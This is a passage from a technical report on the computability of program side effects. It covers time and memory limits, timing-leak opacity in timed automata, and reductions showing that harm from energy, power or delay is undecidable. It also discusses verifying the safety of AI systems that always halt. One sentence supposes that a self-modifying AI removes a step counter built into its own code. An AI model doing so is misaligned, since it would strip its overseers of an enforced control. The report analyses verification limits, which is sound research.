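### Programs that a verifier wrongly rejects

A verifier can be sound but incomplete, like Yudkowsky's nonperson predicate. Baldan and colleagues use the relaxed condition to show that such a verifier must wrongly reject programs across a very wide range, not just a few.

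The paper's example is a verifier that accepts only programs whose running time grows at least as fast as n³. The verifier always gives an answer, so the set of programs it rejects is decidable. This set contains a whole cost class, because the verifier must reject every constant-time program. By Theorem 4.3, the set would be undecidable if it also excluded every program in some cost class, so it must contain at least one program from each class. The verifier therefore rejects some programs with exponential running time, although they meet the bound.

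A safety verifier would more likely test for an upper limit, and the same argument works in that direction. A verifier that accepts only programs that run in polynomial time rejects all programs that run in exponential time, so it must also reject some that run in constant time. If the relation considers the computed function as well as the running time, the verifier must reject some program that sorts in time proportional to n log n.

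The verifier must reject infinitely many of these fast sorting programs. If it rejected only finitely many, a programmer could list them in a table and make the verifier accept any program in the table. The new verifier would still be sound but would reject no program in that class, which is impossible.

A rejection alone is therefore no evidence of how fast a program runs. Verifiers may still be useful, because the theorem does not determine how often they go wrong on the programs people actually write. A verifier can also accept at least one program for every function computable in polynomial time. For example, it can accept only programs with a built-in clock that stops them after nᵏ + k steps, where k is a number written in the first line. An algorithm can recognise such programs by their form, and all of them run in polynomial time. Every function computable in polynomial time has a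 program of this kind, since a clock with a large enough k can be added to any polynomial-time program for it. This verifier rejects nearly all programs, but programmers willing to add the clock can still compute every one of these functions.

Two papers from 2026 return to Rice's theorem, though both deal with extensional properties. In *Elusive but Coverable*, Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) study a similar contrast between recognising every program with a property and finding one for each function. They consider program analyses that use approximations, such as representing a set of numbers by its smallest and largest members. Such an analysis would represent the inputs 1 and 3 by the interval from 1 to 3, which also contains 2. For a program that returns its input, this loses no further precision, since the outputs 1 and 3 span the same interval. But if a program returns 0 for odd numbers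 and 100 for even ones, its only real output on these inputs is 0, while the analysis has to allow for anything from 0 to 100.

Carpenter and Giacobazzi fix an approximation and a set of inputs that it cannot represent exactly. They prove that no algorithm can decide for which programs the approximation loses nothing, unless the approximation keeps no information at all. No algorithm can even list exactly those programs. But an algorithm can list a subset that includes at least one program for every function those programs compute. Carpenter and Giacobazzi call such a subset a covering. The clocked programs are a covering for polynomial time.

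They define loss of precision so that it depends only on the function a program computes, and they derive the undecidability from Rice's theorem itself. Their result therefore applies the theorem without extending it to how programs run. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) also keeps to the original theorem. It gives a new proof using Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to tell whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, and notes that explicit limits on resources make questions about programs decidable.

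### Descriptions that break the conditions

None of these theorems covers exact step counts. Baldan and colleagues give the example of halting in exactly n² + 2 steps and write that such properties can hardly fit their framework, but they offer no proof. There is a short proof for a semantics consisting of outputs and exact step counts. If such a semantics met both of their conditions, Theorem 4.3 would make it undecidable whether a program halts within seven steps on input 0. Simulating the program for seven steps decides this, so the semantics must fail at least one of the conditions.

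The problem is that an interpreter takes several steps to carry out one step of the program it runs, and a program that computes its own parameter takes longer than one that receives it. Both differences can be ignored when running time is measured up to a constant factor, but not when steps are counted exactly.

The semantics that counts the variables a program accesses during a run lacks the strong parameter-fixing property for another reason. The property requires some program whose description has no values (the case in which b never halts on v). Under this semantics, every program has a value, even if its run never ends, because its text contains only finitely many variables.

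A property can be undecidable even if it doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 4.3. One example is whether a program accesses more than k variables, where k is a fixed number large enough to simulate any program. For any program a and input i, we can write a program that simulates a on i using k variables and accesses one more if the simulation ends. This program accesses more than k variables exactly when a halts on i, so the property is undecidable by reduction from the halting problem.

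Blum's axiom about halting also limits what the clique theorem covers. A run that never ends has no defined complexity, so all programs that halt on no input are similar to one another, whatever they do while running. One such program might idle forever, while another might keep reading the same rows of memory, which can do the damage of a Rowhammer attack. Every clique contains both programs or neither.

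### Harm within a single clique

The theorems do cover harm that depends on how fast a program's resource use grows. Suppose an operator counts a program as harmful if its energy use grows exponentially with input length. On a fixed model of the hardware, the harmless programs then form a non-trivial clique, and no algorithm can recognise exactly those programs.

Few of the harms in the third section are of this kind. Merge sort with a year of pointless calculation added is similar to plain merge sort, because a year is a fixed number of steps. If one chatbot always produced 46 times as many reasoning tokens as another for the same answers, the two would be similar, though one would cost 46 times as much to run. Firefly fills the pauses in AI training with useless work. Training with it would count as similar to training without it if the slowdown stayed within a fixed factor on every input,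 but only training without it makes the load on the power grid rise and fall.

Growth rates are also a poor guide to actual harm for a more general reason. Two programs for the same function are similar if their resource use differs on only finitely many inputs. People will only ever run a program on finitely many inputs, so the program's clique places no limit on the resources those runs use.

Leaks through running time show the same gap. For a secret exponent of n binary digits, the textbook procedure for raising a number to a power takes between n − 1 and 2(n − 1) operations, depending on how many digits are 1. The protected version always takes 2(n − 1). If each operation takes about the same time, the two programs' running times differ by a factor of at most about two, so the programs are similar, but only the textbook version leaks the secret. The programs whose running time does not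 reveal a secret therefore do not form a clique, and Asperti's theorem does not settle whether an algorithm can recognise them.

The relaxed theorem does apply to these programs, because it needs only one class whose programs all have the property and one whose programs all lack it. Programs that never halt form a class without this kind of leak, since they have no running time that could reveal a secret. Consider a program that always returns 0, but takes n steps if a secret bit is 0 and n² steps if it is 1, where n is the length of the public part of its input. Any program similar to it also leaks, since constant factors cannot close the gap between n and n² on long inputs. So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its running time depends on the secret.

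But this argument works only because the verifier must handle programs that never halt and delays that grow without limit. Cryptographers usually ask the narrower question of whether a program that is certain to halt leaks information through delays of a few microseconds. The two versions of the exponentiation procedure are programs of this kind, but they belong to the same clique, so a theorem that only compares whole cliques cannot show that they are hard to tell apart.

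## The view that each resource property needs its own proof

The theorems in the previous section do not cover exact step counts or any leak that stays within a constant factor. On this view, no single theorem can fill that gap, because some properties of how a program runs are decidable and others are not. A small change in the limit, the kind of machine or what an observer can measure may make a decidable property undecidable, or the reverse. Anyone who calls a particular side effect undecidable therefore has to prove it for that side effect.

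### Fixed limits on steps and memory

The first section showed that Rice's proof fails for the limit of 200,000 steps on lists of 1,000 numbers, but left open whether it is decidable that a program meets this limit. It is, at least for numbers of a fixed size. With 64-bit integers, there are 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. That is too many to test in practice, but the number is finite, so an algorithm can run the program on each list for 200,000 steps and answer yes if it always finishes and no otherwise.

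A limit that has to hold on every input looks harder, because there are infinitely many inputs. Suppose a Turing machine must halt within k steps whatever its input. The head starts on the first symbol and moves at most one cell per step, so in k steps it can read only the first k symbols. Anything after them makes no difference. It is therefore enough to run the machine for k steps on every input of at most k symbols. For a limit of seven steps and inputs written in 0s and 1s, that means 255 short runs. (A fixed limit on energy is decidable in the same way if every step uses at least one unit.)

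Memory needs a different argument, because a program can run forever in very little of it. Take a machine with q states and g tape symbols, and ask whether it stays within the first s cells of its tape on a given input. A configuration is a complete description of the machine at one moment: its state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. As long as the machine stays within s cells, it has at most

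q · s · gˢ

configurations. Each configuration determines the next, so if one of them recurs, the machine goes round the same loop forever. An algorithm can run the machine for q · s · gˢ steps. By then the machine has left the s cells, halted or repeated a configuration, and in the last two cases it will never exceed the limit. With five states, two symbols and ten cells, 51,200 steps are enough.

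The same run shows whether the machine halts, so halting on a given input is decidable for any machine with a known memory limit. This only works if each memory cell holds one of finitely many symbols. The previous section's question about whether a program accesses more than k variables is undecidable because a variable can hold an arbitrarily large number, so a run can go on forever without repeating a configuration.

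### Limits that grow with the input

Most practical limits allow more time for longer inputs. Let T(n) be the number of steps a machine may take on an input of n symbols. In *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Gajser (2013) worked out for which limits T an algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine stays within the limit on every input. The answer depends on how many tapes the machine has.

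A multi-tape machine reads its input from one tape and does its work on others. An algorithm can check whether such a machine keeps to the time limit T(n) exactly when T(n) is less than n + 1 for some n. Suppose T(5) is less than 6. A machine that keeps to the limit then takes at most five steps on inputs of five symbols, so it never reads a sixth symbol and takes at most five steps on longer inputs too. The algorithm tests all inputs of up to five symbols and notes the longest time on those with exactly five. That time is between one and five steps, so the algorithm can store in advance, for each of the five cases, whether the limit also holds for longer inputs.

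One odd consequence of this condition is that an algorithm can check the limit n³ but not the limit n³ + 1. The limit n³ allows no steps on the empty input, and every machine takes at least one, so the answer is always no. The limit n³ + 1 can't be checked because it is never less than n + 1.

The proof of undecidability uses the length of the input to set how many steps of another machine are simulated. Given any machine H, one can build a machine that moves along its input one symbol at a time and, with each move, simulates one step of H started on a blank tape. If H is still running when an input of length n ends, the new machine halts after exactly n + 1 steps; otherwise it loops forever. So if H never halts, the new machine stays within the limit n + 1 and every larger limit. If H does halt, the new machine runs forever on all long enough inputs and exceeds every limit. A test for any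 one of these limits would therefore decide the halting problem.

A one-tape machine has to keep its input, its working and any counter on the same tape. Gajser proved that no algorithm can check whether such a machine runs for at most T(n) steps on every input of length n, for all n, if T(n) is always at least n + 1 and grows at least as fast as n log n. If T grows more slowly than n log n, an algorithm can check this, provided that T is simple enough to calculate with. Every limit of the form Cn + D, with C and D given, is simple enough.

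The boundary moves because a clock takes more steps on one tape. The head can't read the clock and work on the simulation at the same time, so it has to travel between them. In Gajser's construction, the machine covers the tape with about n marks and sweeps back and forth over them. Each sweep erases all but a fixed fraction of the marks. The machine also simulates one or two steps of H in every two sweeps. If one mark in ten survives each sweep, a million marks are gone after seven sweeps. The number of sweeps grows like log n and each takes about n steps, so the clock takes on the order of n log n steps.

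A machine held to a slower-growing limit has too little time to run such a clock or do much else. Gajser proves this with crossing sequences, a tool from the 1960s. A crossing sequence lists the states the machine is in each time its head crosses a particular boundary between two cells. These states are all the information the machine carries across that boundary. If the machine keeps to a limit that grows more slowly than n log n, its crossing sequences have a maximum length, which an algorithm can calculate from the limit and the number of states. Only finitely many sequences are then possible, so on a long input the same one must occur at two boundaries. Cutting out the input between those boundaries does not change what the machine does on the rest. Every long input is therefore a combination of short pieces from a finite set. The algorithm counts the steps the machine spends on each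 piece and checks whether any combination would exceed the limit.

It follows that a one-tape machine whose running time grows more slowly than n log n runs in linear time. It can also do only what a finite automaton, a machine with no memory beyond its current state, can do. A finite automaton can check whether a text contains a given word, but not whether the two halves of a text of any length are the same. Only very weak programs can meet the time limits that an algorithm can check. The multi-tape result applies better to ordinary computers, because they can keep a counter in one place while they work in another.

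Even for one-tape machines, checking takes a lot of computation. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn + D*, studied machines that can have several possible next steps and must keep to the limit whichever they take. It is enough to examine inputs, and pieces of inputs, up to a certain length. For a machine with 50 states and a limit of 100n + 1 steps, the bound on that length is a 171-digit number. Cleverer methods can avoid listing all those inputs, but Gajser also proved that, for this limit, no algorithm decides the question in time proportional to q²⁴, where q is the number of states, even if the algorithm is allowed to guess.

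### When the constants are left open

Programmers often want to know only how fast a program's running time grows, whatever the constants. Gajser proved that no algorithm decides whether a machine runs in constant, polynomial or exponential time when the constants are unspecified. This result holds for both kinds of machine and also follows from Asperti's theorem.

A short proof shows that no algorithm can decide whether a multi-tape machine runs in constant time. Given a machine H, we can build a machine M that simulates H on a blank tape and stops when H halts or after n steps, whichever comes first, where n is the length of M's input. If H halts, M's running time has a fixed limit, and if H never halts, M's running time grows with the length of the input. A test for constant time would therefore decide whether H halts, even though the machines being tested all halt on every input.

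So an algorithm can decide whether a machine always halts within a given number of steps, such as five, but not whether such a number exists. It can still search for one by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on, which makes constant time semi-decidable. This is an exception to the previous section's result that every semi-decidable clique is extensional, which can fail when programs may stop before reading their whole input. Polynomial time, as the previous section showed, is not even semi-decidable.

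Whether an algorithm can confirm that a program runs in linear time again depends on the machine. For a one-tape machine, an algorithm can test every pair of constants C and D in turn and will find one that works if it exists. For multi-tape machines, no such search can succeed in every case. The previous section's argument about polynomial time also applies here if its program counts to n² instead of 2ⁿ.

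### What an observer learns from timing

A leak through running time is harder to define than a time limit, because it depends on a comparison between runs and on what the observer can see. Whether an arbitrary program has such a leak is undecidable, as the previous section showed, so researchers have studied the question in timed automata, a simpler model of systems that depend on time.

A timed automaton has finitely many locations and a few clocks that all run at the same rate. Whether it can move from one location to another may depend on the clock readings, and a move can reset some clocks to zero. An algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton ever reaches a given location, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given line. To study leaks, researchers mark some locations as secret. The automaton is opaque if anything an observer sees during a run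 that visits a secret location could also have come from a run that visits none.

Cassez (2009), in *The Dark Side of Timed Opacity*, describes a system that performs either action *a* or action *c*, and then action *b*. An observer sees only *b* and wants to know whether *a* came first. If *b* happens at time 1 after *a* and at time 2 after *c*, the observer can always tell with a clock but never without one.

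Cassez proved that opacity is undecidable when the observer sees some of the events together with their exact times. The proof starts from the undecidable question of whether a timed automaton accepts every sequence of timed events. Cassez adds a location so that the automaton can follow any sequence, then treats every non-accepting location as secret. The altered automaton is opaque exactly when the original accepts every sequence. Opacity remains undecidable even if each clock can only measure the time since one particular event last occurred, a restriction that makes many other questions about timed automata decidable.

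Opacity becomes decidable if the observer sees only the total running time, as André, Lime and colleagues showed in *Guaranteeing Timed Opacity using Parametric Timed Model Checking* (2022). An algorithm can calculate the set of possible durations for runs that visit the secret location and the set for runs that avoid it. Both sets are made up of whole numbers and the gaps between them, in patterns that repeat regularly, so the algorithm can compare them.

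One of their examples is a Java program that compares a user's input with a secret and waits for a different length of time depending on the result. In their model, one path through the program takes between 1,024 and 1,029 units of time and the other between 2,048 and 2,053, so a single measurement shows which path the program took. They then make the second wait only 0.2% longer than the first and let the other instructions vary more, which changes the ranges to 1,024 to 1,034 and 1,026.048 to 1,036.048. A time in the overlap doesn't show which path the program took, but a time below or above the overlap still does. If the wait lengths are unknown, no general algorithm can decide whether some choice of them would make a system opaque.

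Deciding the total-time case can still take extremely long. Dépernet and Lefaucheux (2026), in *Execution-Time Opacity in (Controllable) Timed Automata is Hard*, proved that it is complete for the complexity class co-NEXPTIME, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Part of the reason is that the only running time that reveals the secret may be doubly exponential in the size of the automaton. They also considered a scheduler that permits or blocks certain actions at certain times to hide the secret. Deciding whether a suitable schedule exists is even harder, and becomes undecidable if the scheduler can change which actions it permits at arbitrarily precise moments.

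Between these cases, small changes to the automaton or the observer can determine whether opacity is decidable. André, Dépernet and Lefaucheux (2024), in *The Bright Side of Timed Opacity*, returned to Cassez's observer, who sees events and their times. They confirmed Cassez's suggestion that the problem might be easier if time advances in whole units, showing that opacity is then decidable. It is also decidable if the observer sees only a fixed number of events. For an automaton with a single clock, opacity is decidable if all its moves are visible, but not if some are hidden.

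An attacker who times a whole RSA calculation sees only its total duration, while someone eavesdropping on a chatbot sees when each packet arrives. A real eavesdropper has a clock of limited precision and can record only a limited number of packets, so the decidable cases seem closer to practice. But the results apply to a system whose possible delays are already written into the model. André, Lime and colleagues left out the effects of caches and of processors that start work before it is clear the work is needed, because modelling those effects is a difficult problem in itself.

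The following table lists the verdicts so far. "Confirmable" means semi-decidable.

| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Halts within k steps on every input, for a given k | Decidable |
| Stays within s memory cells on a given input | Decidable |
| Keeps to a limit T(n), multi-tape machine, T(n) below n + 1 for some n | Decidable |
| Keeps to a limit T(n), multi-tape machine, T(n) never below n + 1 | Undecidable |
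| Keeps to a limit that grows more slowly than n log n, one-tape machine | Decidable if the limit is simple enough to calculate with |
| Keeps to a limit that grows at least as fast as n log n and is never below n + 1, one-tape machine | Undecidable |
| Runs in constant time, constant unspecified | Undecidable but confirmable |
| Runs in linear time, constants unspecified | Undecidable; confirmable for one-tape machines only |
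| Runs in polynomial or exponential time, constants unspecified | Undecidable and not confirmable |
| Timed automaton hides its secret from an observer of total running time | Decidable |
| Timed automaton hides its secret from an observer of events and exact times | Undecidable |
| The same, with time in whole units or a fixed number of observations | Decidable |

### Building AI systems that always halt

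If some limits make questions about programs decidable, developers could build those limits into AI systems. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the published version of their 2024 paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose that every AI system be guaranteed to reach a final state after finitely many steps. They write that securing this property "also ensures the decidability of other non-trivial properties of such systems".

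Their simplest case is a neural network without loops, which does a fixed amount of computation for each answer. If its input is always L bits long, one can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and have the judge examine every output. They acknowledge that this is impractical for large L, and suggest limiting systems to about 2⁸⁰ possible states instead of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ that a megabit of memory allows. Checking 2⁸⁰ states at a billion a second would still take about 38 million years.

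Loops can remove the guarantee. A language model produces tokens until it produces one that marks the end, which might never happen, so developers cut it off after a fixed number. An agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may itself never stop. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward. The penalty is a weaker safeguard because it leads to halting only if the system actually chooses its actions by the penalised score, while the counter stops the system however it chooses them.

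A counter also provides a known bound on the number of steps. A program that always stops within B steps can read at most B symbols of its input, so an algorithm can, in theory, run it to the end on every combination of symbols it could read. The algorithm can then determine whether the program ever returns a forbidden output, how much memory it needs and whether its number of steps depends on a secret.

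Requiring programs to halt does not make their safety decidable. The second section described programs that always finish within a time limit that grows with the input's length, yet are safe exactly when some arbitrary computation never halts. No algorithm can decide whether such programs are safe. Every machine in Gajser's proof for constant time also halts, so a property of the run can be undecidable even for machines that always halt.

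Melo and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong. It holds for their neural network because the inputs have a fixed length, so there are finitely many of them and one can run the network on each until it halts. For a system that accepts inputs of any length, the claim requires a bound on the number of steps that does not grow with the input.

Melo and colleagues also answer the objection that every question about real computers is decidable because their memory is finite. They reply that checking each computer would require a much larger one. But checking whether a machine halts on a given input takes only about twice as much memory, because it is enough to simulate the machine and count its steps, as with the memory limit above. The obstacle is time, since a machine with M bits of memory can run for up to 2ᴹ steps before it halts or repeats a state.

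*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* replies directly to the proposal. It concedes that safety is decidable for one fixed finite system, but argues that the check can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It assumes, as is widely believed, that such problems have no polynomial-time solution in general, and concludes that some checks must take exponential time. That doesn't follow, because some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential, but the checks could still be far too slow to use.

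The reply's main objection is that a guarantee for one finite system isn't enough. A system that modifies itself could end up on different hardware, so the guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration. Here the paper relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic (the standard logic of "every" and "some") that are true in every finite structure. The proof describes a machine's complete run, from start to halt, as a grid of times and tape cells. Some finite grid fits this description exactly when the machine halts, so deciding what is true of all finite grids would solve the halting problem.

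This changes the question from whether one bounded system is safe to whether systems of every size are safe. Whether a program runs in constant time is undecidable for the same reason, although an algorithm can check whether it stays within any given number of steps. If the hardware available to a system has a known maximum, the system has finitely many configurations, and all of them can in principle be checked. The reply therefore applies to systems that could keep acquiring hardware without limit, and does not weaken the case for a known step bound. But a system that can rewrite its own code could remove a step counter built into that code, so the bound holds only if something outside the system enforces it.

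## Whether a program can be run harmlessly until it acts

Proofs that harm is undecidable often use a program that runs an arbitrary computation and, if that computation ends, does something harmful. The proof works only if the computation itself does no harm. People who define harm by outputs can assume this, but people who think that running a program can itself do harm have reason to doubt it.

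### A program that harms if another one halts

Alfonseca and colleagues gave the best-known argument of this kind in 2016 and published it in 2021. They define the "harming problem" as deciding whether running a given program on given data will harm humans, and they prove it undecidable as follows.

1. Suppose an algorithm called Harm solves the problem. For any program and input, it halts and correctly answers whether the run will harm humans.
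2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to call HarmHumans. If T never halts, HaltHarm never gets that far.
4. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts on I.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm with T and I as its data. The answer tells us whether T halts on I. Since no algorithm can do this for every T and I, Harm cannot exist.

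The argument for HaltHarm is a direct reduction from the halting problem. Rice's proof has to replace one program with another that computes the same function, so it needs an extensional property. The HaltHarm argument makes no such replacement, so it could in principle cover harm from heat or delay as well as harm from outputs.

Step 4 follows from step 3 only if running T harms nobody. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that running T cannot harm humans, "as a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". This is true of a Turing machine as a mathematical object. But HaltHarm can harm people only when a physical computer runs it, and that computer also draws power and takes time while it is running T.

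The premise matters only when T never halts. If T halts, HarmHumans does harm whether or not T has already done some. So the argument depends on the claim that a computation can run forever without harming anyone.

Two papers from November 2026 build similar programs and are more explicit about this. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) assumes that a program can run a copy of another program internally without the copy's operations reaching the outside. The observer in this model sees neither the internal steps nor a clock.

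Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe an agent that asks a computer to run a tool p and, if p halts, to run a dangerous program q. They define a program as dangerous if it computes the same function as q. As long as p is not dangerous itself, the agent is unsafe exactly when p halts. They prove that a suitable p always exists by starting with a universal program, which can run any other program. If it computes the same function as q, they add a last step that replaces its output with 0. The new program halts on the same inputs but computes a different function, so it is not dangerous.

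That proof depends on defining danger by the function a program computes, and it leaves out the effects of running p. If p never returns, the agent is stuck and counts as safe, however much electricity p uses.

Whether a program can be run harmlessly until it acts depends on which side effect causes the harm. The three tests that follow, on energy, power and delay, were derived for this report rather than taken from these papers.

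### Total energy

Suppose a run is harmful if it uses more than a fixed amount of energy, and every step uses at least a known minimum. Any run that goes on long enough is then harmful. If T never halts on I, HaltHarm exceeds the limit in its first stage. If T halts, the second stage can use enough energy to exceed it. HaltHarm is therefore harmful for every T and I, so we can't use a correct answer about its harmfulness to determine whether T halts on I.

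An algorithm can decide whether a program will do harm by exceeding a fixed energy limit on a given input, as it can for other fixed limits on a run, if a model of the hardware gives the energy each step uses. With a limit of one kilowatt-hour and a minimum of one nanojoule per step, the algorithm has to simulate at most about 3.6 quadrillion steps, which would take about six weeks at a billion steps a second.

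The decidability of harm here depends on the minimum energy per step. If a program could halve the energy of each successive step, starting at half a unit, even an endless run would use no more than one unit in total. HaltHarm could then run T in this mode and switch to full power afterwards, which would make harm undecidable again. No real machine behaves like this, because real processors draw some power for as long as they are switched on.

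The same reasoning covers other harms that accumulate at a minimum rate, such as a bill charged by the second.

### Peak power

Now suppose a run is harmful if its power draw ever exceeds a limit. A program can keep its power draw low by computing slowly, even if it uses a great deal of energy in total.

The 50,000 GPUs in the earlier example of AI training together draw 35 megawatts at full load and about 7 while they pause. Suppose the limit is 20 megawatts. A program can run T on I using one GPU while the others idle, which adds less than a kilowatt. If T halts, the program runs all 50,000 at full load. It exceeds the limit if and only if T halts on I, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will exceed it.

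This reduction works only if the machine has an unlimited supply of storage that holds data without power, as magnetic tape does. T may need more and more memory as it runs, and a computer's main memory uses power just to hold its data. Suppose every memory cell in use draws at least a known minimum of power, and the machine's configuration determines its total power. Then a limit on power also limits memory, which makes peak power decidable.

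### A delay that depends on a secret

In the third test, a program is harmful if its running time depends on a secret bit. A program can first run T on I without reading the bit. If T halts, the program reads the bit, waits one second if it is 0 and two seconds if it is 1, and returns 0. If T never halts, the program never returns, whatever the bit is. The program therefore leaks the bit if and only if T halts on I, so leakage through running time is undecidable in general.

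The theorems about growth rates led to the same conclusion, but they needed delays that grow without limit and programs that might never halt. In the new reduction, a delay of one microsecond is enough. A small change also makes it work for programs that always halt. Let the program simulate T on I for as many steps as its public input has symbols. If T has halted by then, the program waits an extra microsecond when the bit is 1. Otherwise it returns at once. This program halts on every input, and it leaks the bit on some input if and only if T halts on I. (For any one input, the question is easy: run the program with each value of the bit and compare the times.)

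The reduction does not carry over to timed automata, for which this kind of leak is decidable, because they cannot run an arbitrary T.

*Decidability and Proof Systems for Language-Based Noninterference Relations* (Dam, 2006) used a similar reduction for leaks through the values of variables. It constructs a system with three parts that run in parallel. The first runs an arbitrary program that does not mention the secret, and then sets a flag. The second waits for the flag and then copies the secret into a variable that the observer can read. The third loops forever. The system is secure exactly when the arbitrary program never ends, whatever the starting values of its variables.

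Dam also studied a stricter definition of security, for an attacker who can count the program's steps and change its public variables while it runs. In one of Dam's examples, a program sets a public variable to 0 and then copies the secret into it only if the variable equals 1. On its own, the program never copies the secret, but it counts as insecure because an attacker could change the variable to 1 between the two instructions.

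This stricter property is decidable if an algorithm can answer basic logical questions about the expressions in the program. The two-stage construction can't be used to prove it undecidable, because the line that copies the secret makes the program insecure whether or not the computation before it ever ends. The answer is therefore the same for every T, as with total energy.

Whether a search will find every leak also depends on what the observer can see. If the observer has a clock, one can run the program with both values of the secret side by side. Once one run finishes before the other, their running times differ, so leaks through running time are semi-decidable. Pérez-Acle considers an observer without a clock, who sees only the sequence of values the program publishes. If the program has published a value in one run and nothing yet in the other, the missing value may still come, and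 no finite wait can rule that out. Pérez-Acle proves that neither leaking nor keeping the secret is semi-decidable for this observer.

### Restricting the first stage to arithmetic

Suffering inside a computation is a different problem for the premise. If a detailed enough simulation of a being can suffer, T might be such a simulation and might run forever. HaltHarm would then do harm even though T never halts, and step 4 would fail. Running T slowly presumably wouldn't help. Every T that runs forever exceeds a limit on total energy, but only some choices of T simulate a being that can suffer, so choosing T from a narrower family can repair the argument. This repair is also an original derivation.

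Let T be a search for integer solutions of a polynomial equation. It goes through all combinations of integers in a fixed order, calculates both sides of the equation for each, and halts when they are equal. The search never halts for x² + y² = 3, but it does halt for x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, after a very long time. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found the first known solution of the second equation in 2019, using much cleverer methods, and each of its three numbers has 17 digits. A search that tried smaller numbers first would go through more than 10⁵¹ combinations before reaching this solution.

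No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether the search halts. This result answers Hilbert's tenth problem in the negative. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

A program can run one of these searches and, if the search succeeds, simulate a suffering being. If the simulation really contains suffering and a search that never succeeds contains none, each such program causes suffering if and only if its equation has a solution. No algorithm can therefore decide which of these programs cause suffering. The argument applies to any formal definition of suffering that meets both conditions, though integrated information theory may not provide one for ordinary computers.

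The argument has to assume that the search for a solution is harmless only when the search never succeeds, because if a solution exists, the program causes suffering in its second stage anyway. The equations in Matiyasevich's theorem can encode the run of any Turing machine, and a solution is then a record of a complete run, possibly one that simulates a being in pain. Even in a search that never succeeds, some of the failed candidates will encode fragments of such records, so the argument requires that doing arithmetic on a record of pain is not itself painful.

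Pérez-Acle describes a program that does a similar search. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote. A single program like this can't establish undecidability, because an algorithm could have the right answer for it built in. The proof needs an infinite family of programs. Pérez-Acle also gives a general version, in which the program searches for anything that a fixed test can recognise. Searches for solutions of polynomial equations are a special case.

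### The harmless-run condition

The successful reductions all meet one condition. A kind of harm is undecidable if there is a family of computations for which the following hold:

- no algorithm can decide which members of the family halt
- the members that never halt do no harm while they run
- some routine does harm whenever a program calls it after one of them has halted.

The proof is the same as for HaltHarm. Join a member of the family to the harmful routine, and the resulting program does harm if and only if that member halts. (The joining must not add any harm of its own.)

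The family of computations that a program can run harmlessly can depend on how the program runs them. For peak power, the family can include every computation, as long as the program runs each one slowly and stores its data without using power. The same is true for a Rowhammer attack if an interpreter runs each T and spaces out its reads so that it doesn't open any row of memory too often. This slows T down without changing whether it halts, and the program can start hammering only if T halts.

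A harm that fails the condition may still be undecidable. Suppose a program does harm exactly when it runs forever, perhaps because it blocks a machine that other people need. No endless computation is harmless, so no family meets the condition. But deciding whether a program does this harm means deciding whether it halts, which is impossible in general.

Engineers can also try to build systems that cannot run such a family. CSER argues, in reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, that even a very capable AI could be designed not to execute arbitrary subroutines. The polynomial example shows that banning arbitrary code is not enough. A mathematics assistant that searches without a time limit for solutions to any equation a user enters runs only one fixed procedure, yet it can still run every computation the proof requires. With a fixed limit on the length of each search, it could not.

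CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Pérez-Acle has some evidence for this from 2.2 million randomly generated programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden operation, and most of those did so within a few steps. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, 30.2% had not performed it after 8 steps, but only 0.2% had not done so after 32. Programs that compute for long before acting are therefore rare among random ones. However, random instructions are a poor model of an AI system, and an attacker could write such a program on purpose.

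### A checker that does no harm

Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that checking a program for harm must not itself harm anyone, and infer that the checker has to simulate the program in isolation. Their assumption about the checker is enough for another impossibility proof, which needs no premise about T.

The proof adapts Prok's self-referential argument about consciousness detectors. A program runs the checker on the program's own text. It then stops if the checker answers "harmful" and calls HarmHumans if the checker answers "harmless". If running the checker is always harmless, its answer is wrong in both cases.

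So if some routine can reliably cause a harm, a checker that is always right must sometimes cause that harm itself when it runs on the same machine. Franco and Gershenson give a similar proof about an agent that consults a predictor and then does the opposite of what it predicts. In their model, consulting the predictor is harmless by definition, because only a request to run a dangerous program counts as unsafe.

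A perfect checker can exist and still be harmful to run, for example when the harm is using too much total energy. Simulating a program up to the energy limit always gives the right answer, but on the same hardware the simulation can use as much energy as the limit allows, or more. Pérez-Acle proves a similar result for time limits. On an ordinary model of a computer, a checker that is always right must, for some programs, take as many steps as the limit allows, up to a constant factor. A checker on a more efficient computer could use less energy than the program it checks. An operator who only wants to prevent the harm does not need a prediction and can instead meter the program's energy use as it runs, cutting the power just before it reaches the limit.

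## Whether a proof about a program covers the machine that runs it

Undecidability limits methods that have to work for every program. An engineer who wants to keep a key secret needs to check only one program, and can write it to be easy to check. Cryptographers do this routinely, and they have tools that automatically prove that a program's running time does not depend on its secrets. But such a proof is about a mathematical description of the program, and any leak comes from the physical processor that runs it.

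### Constant-time programs

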